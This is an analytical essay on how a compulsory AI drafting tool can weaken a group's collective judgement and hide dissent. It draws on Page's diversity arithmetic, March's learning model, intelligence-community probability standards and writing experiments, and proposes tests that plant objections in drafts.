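A shared drafting tool makes a group's judgement worse when it moves people, or the reports they send, towards the same mistake. This can happen even while the tool makes most individuals more accurate. A shared prose style doesn't have this effect by itself. Sourati and colleagues warn in their review that homogenisation could reduce the variety that collective intelligence depends on, and they cite theoretical work on diverse groups in support. That work supports a narrower worry about shared beliefs and errors.

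### Better individuals, worse group

Page (2007), in *Making the Difference*, sets out the basic arithmetic for a group that uses the average of its members' estimates:

Group error = average individual error − variance of the estimates

The errors here are squared distances from the truth, and the variance is the average squared distance of the estimates from their own average. The equation always holds. The difference between a person's estimate and the truth equals the group average's difference from the truth plus that person's difference from the group average. When we square these sums and average them, the cross terms cancel because differences from an average add up to zero.

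In Page's example, seven experts forecast the 2005 NFL draft, in which American football teams take turns to choose new players. The average individual error was 137.3 and the variance of the forecasts was 102.9, so the group's error was the difference, 34.4. The best expert's error was 75. A group always does at least as well as its average member, but Page notes that it doesn't always beat its best member.

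Suppose four engineers estimate how many days a pump will last, and the true answer is 100. The table shows what happens if a shared tool pulls each estimate halfway towards some number of its own.

| | Estimates | Average individual error | Variance | Group error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 80, 90, 110, 130 | 375 | 368.75 | 6.25 |
| Tool pulls halfway to 120 | 100, 105, 115, 125 | 218.75 | 92.19 | 126.56 |
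| Tool pulls halfway to 100 | 90, 95, 105, 115 | 93.75 | 92.19 | 1.56 |

Without a tool, the engineers' errors nearly cancel. The tool that favours 120 brings three of the four closer to the truth, but the group's error rises twentyfold because nearly all the remaining errors lie on the same side. The tool that favours 100 reduces the variance by exactly as much and improves the group's answer. So whether the lost variety harms the group's judgement depends on the tool's bias.

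In this example, a tool that pulls each estimate halfway towards any number between about 64 and 131 makes the average engineer more accurate, but it makes the group more accurate only if the number is between 92.5 and 102.5. An organisation that tested the tool on individual accuracy would approve it in most of the cases where it makes the group less accurate. A weaker pull towards 120 is also harmful. If the tool moves each estimate only a tenth of the way, the average individual error falls to 316.75, but the group's error nearly triples, to 18.06.

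A biased tool can also help a group that is biased the other way. If the engineers had guessed 60, 70, 90 and 110, their average would be 82.5, and moving each guess halfway to 120 would raise the average to 101.25. But nobody could rely on this without knowing both biases.

Changing one term of the equation usually changes the other, so Page reads too much into it when he concludes that diversity matters just as much as individual ability. If a fifth engineer joins the original four and guesses 200, the variance rises from 368.75 to 1,816, but the group's error also rises, from 6.25 to 484. Romaniega (2023) likewise argues that ability and diversity play asymmetric roles. The group is certain to be exactly right if every member is, whereas no amount of variance guarantees even a good answer.

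A tool that only tidied sentences would not change the four numbers. The pull represents the effect of a tool that suggests a typical figure, supplies approved assumptions or softens alarming forecasts.

### Ten people with the judgement of two

The same problem appears when we ask how much a group gains from adding members. Slides by Page split a group's expected error into the square of its shared bias, a part that shrinks as the group grows, and a part that depends on how far members' errors move together. If every judgement has variance σ² and every pair has correlation *r*, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones, the variance of the average of *n* judgements is

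σ²[*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*]

If ten judgements are independent, the correlation *r* between them is 0 and their average has a variance of 0.1σ². If *r* is 0.5, the variance is σ²(0.5 + 0.05), or 0.55σ². Averaging *m* independent judgements gives a variance of σ²/*m*, so these ten are equivalent to 1/0.55, or about 1.8, independent ones. Adding more people barely helps, because the equivalent number can never exceed 1/*r*, which is 2, and it doesn't reduce the shared bias at all.

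Compulsory use differs most from voluntary use in how much it correlates the group's errors. Suppose only five of the ten judges use the tool, and only their errors become correlated, at 0.5. The variance of the average is then 0.2σ², the same as for five independent judges. If the other five must use the tool too, the group is equivalent to only 1.8 independent judges. A study of an organisation where half the staff had opted in would therefore miss much of the harm of compulsory use.

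Colleagues' errors are rarely independent, since they share training, data and managers. If the correlation between their errors is already 0.3, ten colleagues are worth 2.7 independent judges, and raising it to 0.5 reduces that number by about a third. The 0.5 is not an estimate for a real drafting tool, because the experiments on idea diversity measured how alike people's answers were, and people can give similar answers without making the same mistakes.

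### An organisation that learns from its own staff

Organisations also revise their judgements over time, and conformity affects how much they can learn. March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, simulated an organisation of 50 people trying to work out 30 facts, each either 1 or −1. Each person starts with a random belief about each fact, which can be 1, −1, or 0 for no opinion. The organisation's official beliefs, which March calls its code, all start at 0.

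In each round, a person who disagrees with a position in the code adopts that position with a fixed probability, the socialisation rate. The code also moves towards the majority view of the people whose beliefs match reality on more facts than the code does. Nobody observes reality directly, so the organisation can improve only by drawing on the variety in its members' starting beliefs. Eventually everyone agrees with the code on everything, whether or not the code is right, and learning stops.

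March ran each setting 80 times and found that faster socialisation led to earlier agreement but fewer correct beliefs. The organisation learned most when members adopted its code slowly and the code was updated quickly from their beliefs. Conforming helps each person at first, because the code is more accurate than the average member. But the code can be improved only by drawing on people who deviate from it, so when everyone conforms quickly, both the code and the staff end up less accurate than they could have been.

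A mixture of quick and slow conformers also did better than a uniform group with the same average rate. The slow conformers produced most of the improvements but the quick ones gained most from them, so March sees no obvious reason for anyone to choose to be slow. If people could choose whether to use a tool loaded with approved positions, the group would probably keep this mixture, while compulsory use would push everyone towards conforming quickly.

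The harm grows when the world changes. In March's model, each fact had a 2% chance of flipping in every round. With the same staff throughout, the code became more accurate for a while, then gradually fell to the level of chance, because people who all agree have nothing to learn from each other. Replacing about a tenth of the staff in each round prevented this, even though newcomers knew less on average than the people they replaced. March adds that the benefit would shrink considerably if the organisation recruited people whose beliefs already matched the code. A tool that rewrote newcomers' first memos to match the official line would remove the same benefit.

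March's model assumes that the code registers people's beliefs perfectly, but real organisations learn from what people write. In the model, the chance that the code changes is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, where *p* is how readily the code learns and *k* is the number of better-informed people who disagree with it minus the number who agree. Suppose *p* is 0.5 and five of seven such people disagree. Then *k* is three, and the code changes with a probability of 87.5%. If nobody changes their mind but a drafting tool leaves two of the five dissenters' memos without a clear position, *k* falls to one and the probability to 50%. If those two memos instead seem to endorse the code, a majority appears to support it and the mistake stays.

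### Agreeing too soon

March's staff can't check their beliefs against the world the way an engineer can go and look at the pump. The philosopher Kevin Zollman simulated groups whose members do gather evidence. Each person repeatedly chooses between two methods, sees their own results and those of some colleagues, and uses whichever method now looks better. Because nobody tests a method after giving it up, a run of bad luck can make the whole group abandon the better one permanently.

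Zollman found that groups whose members saw only a few colleagues' results took longer to agree but were more likely to settle on the better method. Stubborn starting beliefs had a similar benefit. But when he combined the two, people kept their different views for too long, and the group often failed to agree. He concluded that groups need transient diversity, meaning a range of views that lasts long enough for the group to test the options and then gives way to agreement.

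His historical example is the stomach ulcer. In 1954 a gastroenterologist named Palmer examined tissue from more than 1,000 patients, found no bacteria, and concluded that bacteria couldn't live in the human stomach. He had used a stain that doesn't show the relevant species well. Most researchers dropped the bacterial explanation for over two decades, until Robin Warren and Barry Marshall showed that a bacterium causes most ulcers, work that won them a Nobel Prize in 2005. The error spread because so many people accepted the same finding, not because of how their papers were written.

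The benefit of limiting communication is fragile. Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner (2016), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran Zollman's simulations with a wider range of settings. Zollman had given the two methods nearly equal success rates, 50% and 50.1%. When Rosenstock and colleagues raised the better rate to 51%, groups of six that shared less information were only about 2 percentage points more likely to choose correctly, and at 53% the advantage vanished. It also shrank when people collected more data in each round. They advise against restricting communication but think the value of transient diversity, in which a group keeps several solutions in play until it agrees, holds up across models. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that many known ways of improving team decisions work by maintaining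 this diversity.

A house style that makes colleagues' reports easier to read should speed up agreement, as a better-connected network does. Faster agreement is welcome when evidence is plentiful, as with a process that staff repeat every day. It is riskier when evidence is scarce, as with replacing a pump that fails once a decade, because one persuasive early report could settle the question before anyone has tested the alternative.

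### Can a varied team beat a more able one?

In *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004), Lu Hong and Scott Page claimed that a random team drawn from a varied pool of able problem solvers can beat a team of the best individuals.

Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, repeated the simulation behind this claim. The problem is a ring of 2,000 points, each with a random height from 1 to 100, where higher points are better solutions. Each problem solver has three step sizes between 1 and 12. Someone with the steps 3, 7 and 12 checks the point three places ahead and moves there if it is higher, then tries seven places, then 12, and repeats until no step leads higher. Team members take turns, each starting where the last one stopped, until nobody can improve further.

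Teams of nine random solvers reached an average height of 94.82, against 92.53 for teams of the nine best individuals, and did better in 97.6% of 1,000 runs. The best individuals tend to use the same step sizes, so they get stuck in the same places. In one run, all nine used step sizes 4 and 12.

Hong and Page also published a theorem, which Page has called a logical truth like Pythagoras's. The mathematician Thompson argues in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* that it barely goes beyond its assumptions. Those assumptions imply that no solver alone always finds the best answer, that all of them together always do, and that extra copies of one solver add nothing. Thompson illustrates this with six solvers, one of whom is the best. If we draw 50 at random, allowing repeats, the group almost certainly includes all six and so always succeeds. If we draw 10,000 and keep the best 50, we get 50 copies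 of the best solver, which sometimes fails. This is no guide to hiring 50 people, because no two people are identical.

Thompson also reran the simulation with teams chosen to be as diverse as possible, and they did worse than the median random team. Thompson attributes the result to randomness rather than diversity. Grim and colleagues reject part of this critique because other diverse teams regularly beat random ones.

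Grim and colleagues' own objection is more useful to an organisation. On a ring with random heights, doing best on one problem doesn't predict how someone will do on the next, so the "best" solvers are only the luckiest. When Grim and colleagues gave neighbouring points similar heights, some solvers did well on one ring after another, as real experts would, and teams of these experts typically beat more diverse teams. The little evidence from real people is mixed. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* describes an earlier study in which diversity beat ability when people estimated the number of marbles in a jar, but not when the same people solved a statistical problem.

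Thompson's complaint about identical copies has less force when the problem solvers are language models. Ten officials who separately ask the same tool what is wrong with a draft come much closer to consulting ten copies of one solver than if they had asked ten colleagues, although the tool's answers vary somewhat. Similarly, AI systems' reviews of the same scientific paper were more alike than human reviews.

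### Many decision-makers, one algorithm

Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* shows that when decision-makers, such as employers screening job applicants, all rely on the same algorithm, their decisions can get worse overall even if the algorithm is more accurate than any one employer's own judgement. This can happen without any unexpected shock or breakdown. When two employers judge applicants for themselves, the second takes a fresh look at whoever the first didn't hire, but if they share an algorithm, the second gets the next name on the same flawed list.

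A shared drafting tool can make a group's judgement worse even when it improves each member's. Suppose two reviewers check a plan, and each notices a serious fault 70% of the time, independently of the other. Both miss it 9% of the time. If only one of them adopts a tool that raises their success rate to 80%, their errors stay independent and the pair misses the fault 6% of the time. If both adopt the tool and it makes them miss the same faults, the pair misses 20%, more than twice the rate without it. A successful trial with a few volunteers is therefore poor evidence for making the tool compulsory.

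Kleinberg and Raghavan's result concerns an algorithm that ranks people. It applies to a house-style tool only to the extent that the tool supplies the judgement as well as editing the prose, for example by listing a plan's risks or recommending whether to approve it.

### Does uniform prose do any of this?

Uniform prose alone doesn't produce these results. The models deal with estimates, beliefs, search methods and rankings, and two people can put different numbers in identical sentences. If every engineer used the same template to forecast the pump's life, their forecasts of 80, 90, 110 and 130 days would average out just as well, and a manager would probably find them easier to compare.

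But a group's judgement can suffer even when its members' beliefs don't converge. The manager averages the estimates in the memos. If a tool changes those to 100, 105, 115 and 125 days, the manager's answer is off by 11.25 days, even if all four engineers still believe their original figures. Losing one estimate can do nearly as much harm. If the tool replaces the 80-day forecast with "some reliability considerations remain", the manager averages the other three and gets 110, so the error rises from 2.5 days to 10. The lost forecast was less accurate than two of the other three, but it partly offset the one that was 30 days too high.

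Uniform prose could also change how much weight each memo gets. Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues (2014) show that there is always some rule, chosen in advance, that makes the crowd wise, though a simple average doesn't always do so. One such rule gives more weight to people with more skill. If tone had been a guide to skill, AI editing makes this rule harder to apply, because hesitant and confident writers sound more alike.

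The risk to a group's judgement therefore depends mainly on how much content the tool adds or removes, as does the convergence of ideas. In the summary of a talk, Kleinberg warns that simplifying the data used in a decision can also introduce bias, in ways connected to how people form stereotypes.

### When standard forms help ideas travel

In *The Variance Paradox*, Ghafouri (2025) argues that the same process that makes texts more alike can later produce new ideas. Text in a standard form is easier for people in other fields to understand. Ghafouri calls this a fall in translation costs and expects it to let more people combine ideas that used to stay within one specialism. In one example, researchers working on Alzheimer's disease notice that an AI-suggested compound shares a feature with a cancer drug, because both teams now describe molecules the same way.

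AI plain-language rewriting improves comprehension, which gives this argument some support. An accountant who can follow an engineer's memo may point out that the plant has already budgeted for a new pump. Hong and Page's simulation also depends on this kind of exchange, because each solver has to know exactly where the last one stopped. Page describes a similar trade-off, in which a shared way of seeing problems makes communication easier, but if one person gets stuck, everyone gets stuck in the same place.

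Ghafouri predicts a U-shaped path, in which variety and novelty first fall and then recover as people recombine the standardised material. The paper proposes ways to test this prediction but doesn't test it. The prediction would be wrong if novelty kept falling, or if it rose from the start. Ghafouri also accepts that too much convergence would destroy the material people need for new combinations, and expects a slower recovery in fields where errors have serious consequences, such as medicine and law.

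The recovery depends on two conditions that are less likely to be met under a compulsory house style. First, the ideas have to survive the translation. A memo that reduces "cavitation" to "bubbles in the pump" reaches more readers but gives them less they can use. Second, people have to choose, question and combine what the model gives them, since Ghafouri expects no recovery where they simply accept it. Requiring everyone to use the tool can't make them do this. In Röttger and colleagues' study, writers mostly left the AI's paragraph unchanged.

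## Which ways of drafting keep disagreement visible?

Disagreement survives best when a document has a fixed place for it, and when people add their own content before or after the model drafts. Telling a model to preserve the author's position helps much less. Most drafting experiments measure variety, which is only a rough proxy for disagreement, so organisations also need to test their own drafting processes.

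### A house style that demands dissent

A strict common form can bring out differences of opinion that free prose would hide. US intelligence agencies must write their reports to *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive better known as ICD 203. It was issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies. ODNI approved a further revision in June 2023, according to *IC Analytic Standards*.

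ODNI assigns fixed ranges to seven probability terms: almost no chance (1–5%), very unlikely (5–20%), unlikely (20–45%), roughly even chance (45–55%), likely (55–80%), very likely (80–95%) and almost certain (95–99%). Analysts who state a likelihood must use these terms or an approved set of synonyms. ODNI also expects them to assess plausible alternative explanations, to say when a judgement has changed since the last report, and to tell readers about significant differences between agencies. Analysts should not avoid a difficult judgement to reduce the risk of being wrong.

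"Some reliability considerations remain" would fail these rules because it gives neither a likelihood nor a date. A memo that met them might read, "The pump is very likely (80–95%) to fail within a year. The manufacturer disagrees and considers failure unlikely (20–45%)." Both judgements have the same form, so the manager can see at once that the ranges don't overlap.

Congress ordered checks on how intelligence agencies express uncertainty after the 9/11 attacks and a mistaken 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons, according to the National Intelligence University (2024). The classified estimate recorded dissent, but the Senate Intelligence Committee found in 2004 that the public version had removed the names of the dissenting agencies, left out the Air Force's objection to a claim about Iraqi drones, and cut phrases such as "we judge". Human editors made these changes. A rule about dissent therefore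 has to cover every later version of a document, including any summary that an AI writes.

The directive also shows how a compulsory form can fail. Analysts can state their confidence in a judgement, which depends on the quality of the evidence, but the confidence levels have no fixed definitions, unlike the probability terms. The National Intelligence University paper, written in 2019, describes agencies using different criteria, confused readers, and an apparent habit of choosing "moderate" for most reports. A compulsory box for objections could fail in the same way if most people wrote "none". ODNI also wants a clear main message at the start of each report, so a hurried reader may never reach the disagreement.

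### Do readers understand the fixed terms?

Readers understand fixed probability terms much better when the numbers appear beside the words. In *Verbal probabilities* (2019), Wintle, Fraser and colleagues showed 924 people eight sentences from real US intelligence reports, including one that said the situation in Afghanistan would "very likely" continue to deteriorate. People gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability they thought the writers meant. Some saw only the words, and others saw the official range in brackets. The rest could hover over the words to see the range or click a link to the full table.

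The researchers scored each reader by dividing the overlap between the reader's range and the official one by the total span of the two. If a reader takes "likely" to mean 60–75% and the official range is 55–80%, the ranges overlap by 15 points out of a span of 25, so the reader scores 60%. The average score was 32% with words alone and 66% with brackets. Hovering and clicking brought no clear improvement.

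Mandel and Irwin (2021) object in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes* that this score penalises readers for being more precise than the standard. They rescored the same answers by the share of the reader's own range that falls inside the official one, so the reader who said 60–75% scores 100%. Agreement rose to 82% with brackets and 51% with words alone, while the hover and link versions both scored about 60%. On either measure, agreement is much higher when the definition is in the sentence than when it is kept elsewhere, as it is in most house styles. In an earlier experiment on climate reports, people clicked the link to the definitions only one time in eight.

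Like staff who receive documents in a compulsory style, these readers had no say in the wording. But they were members of the public, about half of them Australian. Officials who read such reports every day might do better.

A language model that edits a report also has to interpret its probability terms. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) covers 19 models and 11 probability expressions. Most models translated consistently between words and numbers, but a few did no better than chance. Asking for an explanation made each model's answers more consistent but increased the differences between models. A tool that swaps one probability word for another could therefore change a forecast without anyone noticing. If writers put a number beside each probability word, a simple program can check that both are still there after editing.

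### Help for people who write less easily

A common form doesn't help people who struggle to put an objection into words, but AI assistance might. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025) covers 687,241 complaints made from January 2022 to August 2024 to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which forwards complaints about banks and lenders to the companies for a response. Estimated AI use was slightly higher in areas where fewer adults have a degree, at about 20% compared with 17%. This fits the idea that AI helps less fluent writers, although the people who complain may not be typical of their areas.

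In a separate analysis of more than 820,000 complaints, Minkyu Shin and Jin Kim found that those flagged by an AI detector were more likely to win relief from the company. People who used ChatGPT may have had stronger cases, but the pair's experiments with AI-edited complaints supported the link. *From Complaint Narratives to Monetary Relief* (2026) mentions observational and experimental evidence that consumers increasingly draft complaints with ChatGPT and that these complaints differ measurably in language.

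Petitions did not benefit in the same way. In *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*, Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2025) studied a Change.org tool that drafts a petition from a short description. The United States, Britain and Canada had full access 11 weeks before Australia did, so the researchers could compare trends in the four countries. They estimate that more than half of the petitions written with access were AI-generated.

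The median petition grew by about 54 words, or 49%, and its reading grade rose by 1.5. The average similarity between petitions rose 23%, from 0.240 to 0.296. Independent raters thought the petitions written with access to the tool were better written and more persuasive. Yet petitions were no more likely to reach ten signatures or to attract a comment within 30 days. The share with a comment fell by 2.5 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Corpus and colleagues found the same pattern among people who had written petitions both before and after the tool arrived.

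The most common verbs in petition titles had been short ones such as "stop" and "let", but "implement" and "establish" became much more frequent after the tool arrived. The researchers did not test whether petitioners' demands had changed, but a title that begins with "stop" is an objection, while one that begins with "implement" proposes something new. The AI-written comments on US regulations similarly tended to propose amendments rather than oppose the rules outright.

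A complaint goes to a company that has to answer it, while a petition competes with thousands of others for attention. An objection addressed to the one manager who must approve a plan is more like a complaint, so better wording may help it. One objection among fifty memos is more like a petition, and polish won't make it stand out if every memo is equally polished. A compulsory tool could still remove the disadvantage of clumsy prose. In the study by Röttger and colleagues, AI assistance multiplied the odds of readers placing a writer at a higher level of education by about five, so readers may be less likely to dismiss a sound objection because of how it is written.

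### A group statement with room for critics

Google DeepMind tested a drafting method in which people critique the draft. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues described it in *Science* in 2024, calling it the "Habermas machine" after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who wrote about how fair discussion can lead to agreement. Each member of a small group first writes an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model then drafts several possible group statements. Another model predicts how each member would rank them, and a simulated election picks the winner. The members write critiques of the winning statement, and the system uses them to redraft it.

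The experiments involved 5,734 people. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and rated them clearer, more informative and less biased. The mediators were ordinary participants, so the result is weak evidence of how the system compares with a professional. Analysis of the embeddings suggested that the successful statements incorporated dissenting views while still respecting the majority's position. Opinions within the groups also moved closer together.

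The method protects dissent better than an ordinary house tool because people write down their views before they see any AI text, and those in the minority can say what the draft has missed. An organisation could copy this by sending an AI summary of staff comments back to the people who wrote them.

But the system aims for a single statement of common ground, so the organisation would have to keep the critiques attached for readers to know who still disagrees and why. The participants also had little to lose by criticising a draft, whereas a junior engineer's critique may go to the person who decides on promotions.

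### Where a person's ideas survive

How people and AI divide the work also matters. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, produced short stories in six stages: a plan, a draft, and two rounds of review and revision. They had people do every stage, GPT-4 Turbo do every stage, or people do one job while the model did the rest. They scored variety as 1 minus the average cosine similarity between stories written from the same prompt.

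| What people did | Variety of the final stories |
|---|---|
| Everything | 0.53 |
| Both revisions | 0.40 |
| The plan | 0.36 |
| The draft, from an AI plan | 0.28 |
| Both reviews | 0.21 |
| Nothing | 0.19 |

Reviewers suggested improvements to the story, which the model could use or ignore. The resulting stories were statistically no more varied than those the model wrote alone. An approval step that only lets people comment on an AI draft may therefore add very little. People who revised the stories themselves had far more effect, but they had been told to add their own creativity. The writers in Röttger and colleagues' study had no such instructions and mostly left the AI's paragraph alone.

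A human plan lost some variety as the model drafted and revised the story, but it held up better than a human draft based on an AI plan. This suggests that an engineer writing a memo should decide what to argue before a model drafts any of it, which also helps keep colleagues' judgements independent.

The all-human stories also lost variety, by 0.11 between the draft and the final version, while the all-AI stories gained 0.02. Li and colleagues had another model classify the edits. People often cut or transformed parts of the plot, whereas GPT-4 Turbo mostly paraphrased and elaborated on what was already there. If memos work the same way, a human editor may be more likely to delete an awkward objection, and an AI editor to keep it in milder words. The deletion is easier to spot by comparing versions. These results may not apply to memos, though, because the participants were strangers revising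 fiction, with no technical facts to preserve.

Another option is to let people consult a model but not have it write for them. In the essay experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues, light users mostly asked the model for information or advice. On a map of embeddings, their essays fell among those of people who had no AI. They felt their essays were just as much in their own voice as the unaided writers did, and they sometimes cited expert opinion, which the unaided writers rarely did. But they chose to use the model lightly, and a rule limiting everyone to light use might not work as well. More than a third of reviewers at the conference with a similar rule admitted breaking it.

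Rewards can change how much AI text people keep. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, Jo and Raghavan (2026) ran two randomised trials in which people wrote with or without GPT-5 mini. Half competed for bonuses awarded to the most original work, and half earned bonuses for meeting a quality standard. In the larger trial, 400 people wrote a pitch for a digital camera. Among those with AI, texts written for the originality bonus were significantly more varied than those written for the quality bonus on six of seven embedding measures. In the smaller trial, 200 people wrote short stories, and the differences were in the same direction on most measures but not significant. In both trials, AI-assisted texts were still less varied than unaided ones on most embedding measures.

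People who competed on originality kept consulting the model but copied less from it. In the camera trial, a median of 67% of their final text came from the model, compared with 87% for people rewarded for quality. The originality group's writing was also slightly weaker technically. Everyone with AI had to use it at least once, so these trials are closer to compulsory use than most trials are, although people could discard the output. An organisation would probably do better to reward staff for finding real faults than for being different, because rewarding difference could produce objections nobody believes.

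Adding a second assistant is a less certain remedy. For *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*, Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2026) analysed essays by 247 people who wrote alone, with one general assistant, or with both Claude and ChatGPT in different roles. For argumentative essays, one of the pair raised counterarguments and the other checked logic and evidence. The assistants gave short comments but did not write the essays. The researchers then used a model to extract each essay's main points and measured how similar these were across writers.

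The average similarity between ideas was 0.735 for people writing alone, 0.748 with one assistant and 0.737 with two. One assistant made ideas slightly more alike, while two left them about as varied as no AI did. But the difference between one and two assistants was about 0.01 and was not statistically significant (p = 0.065). The two-assistant setup also differed from the single assistant in both the number of models and their roles, so the experiment can't show which mattered.

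People with two assistants more often felt overwhelmed or confused. One complained that ChatGPT "just kept suggesting counterarguments", as Kumar and colleagues had set it up to do. Staff might start to ignore an assistant whose role is to disagree, particularly if they have to use it for every document.

### Instructing the model, or choosing among its drafts

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to preserve the writer's stance. Röttger and colleagues tested this in a follow-up study in which AI turned 769 writers' bullet points into paragraphs. Without the instruction, AI made writers seem 7.4 points more extreme on a 100-point scale. With a 113-word instruction, the figure was 6.2, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). The instruction may have helped a little, but most of the distortion remained.

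Choosing among several drafts worked better. The team trained one model to predict how extreme an AI paragraph would seem to readers, and another to predict how extreme the writer's own unaided paragraph would have seemed. The AI then wrote several drafts, and the system picked the one whose predicted stance was closest to the writer's own. If the prediction for the writer's paragraph were 70 and the drafts scored 88, 80 and 73, it would pick the one that scored 73. This method cut the distortion by 54.6%, to 3.4 points.

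Fewer writers preferred the AI's version to their own when its paragraphs were more faithful (48.8%, down from 58.9%). Writers had welcomed seeming more confident and clearer, but choosing a less extreme paragraph reduced each of those gains by about 27%. Röttger and colleagues therefore expect developers to have little incentive to build assistants that distort less.

An organisation that makes its tool compulsory doesn't need its staff to like the tool's prose. It could accept plainer drafts to get a more accurate account of what people think, although some staff might then turn to an outside chatbot. Its task would also be easier than the researchers', because the author's full memo already exists and the system can compare each candidate draft with it. The experiment tested a remedy for exaggeration, so an organisation would still need to check that the method also stops a model from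 softening a refusal.

### Planting 20 objections

An organisation can test its pipeline by planting objections in drafts. Staff write 20 realistic drafts, each containing one objection that the testers have recorded. The objections should include flat refusals, hesitant doubts and conditions such as "safe except during a flood", and some should come from people writing in a second language. Each draft then goes through the whole pipeline, including human approval. The approvers should not know which drafts are part of the test, or they will read more carefully than usual.

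Readers who have not seen the originals list every objection they find in the final versions and the reason for each. The testers should mix in some documents without objections, to catch readers who list objections that aren't there. An objection counts as surviving only if a reader reports both the position and the reason, so "Some reliability considerations remain" would not count. The testers withdraw the documents before anyone acts on them.

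If 14 of the 20 objections survive, the estimated survival rate is 70%, with a 95% interval of roughly 48% to 85%. The pipeline could therefore be losing anywhere from about one in seven objections to about half. Even if all 20 survived, the true loss rate could be as high as 16% by the same method. With 80 objections and the same 70% survival, the interval narrows to between 59% and 79%. These intervals assume that objections survive or fail independently, so putting ten of them in one long report would make the result less certain than it looks.

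Readers also miss objections in unedited text, so another group should read the originals. If that group finds 18 objections and the readers of the edited versions find 14, the pipeline probably accounts for about four of the six that the second group missed. Even if four objections were found only in the originals and none only in the edited versions, the evidence would be weak, because chance alone produces a split at least that lopsided one time in eight. The organisation should repeat the test whenever it changes the model or the style guide.

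Planted objections can show whether the pipeline damages dissent, but not whether staff have stopped writing it down. Testing that requires randomly assigning teams to two groups. One group could put whole documents through the tool, while the other uses it for everything except a short section of objections, which stays in the author's own words. The organisation should assign whole teams, because colleagues read and imitate each other's documents. It should also keep teams that ignored the rule in their assigned group when comparing results, since excluding them would bring back self-selection.

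The main outcome would be the number of distinct objections that reach the decision-maker. The organisation could also ask the decision-maker to recall those objections, and later record any faults that nobody had raised. If teams normally raise six objections per decision, with a standard deviation of two between teams, the organisation would need about 16 teams in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to four. Detecting a fall to five would take about 63 teams in each group, so most organisations would have to pool their results with others that use the same tool.
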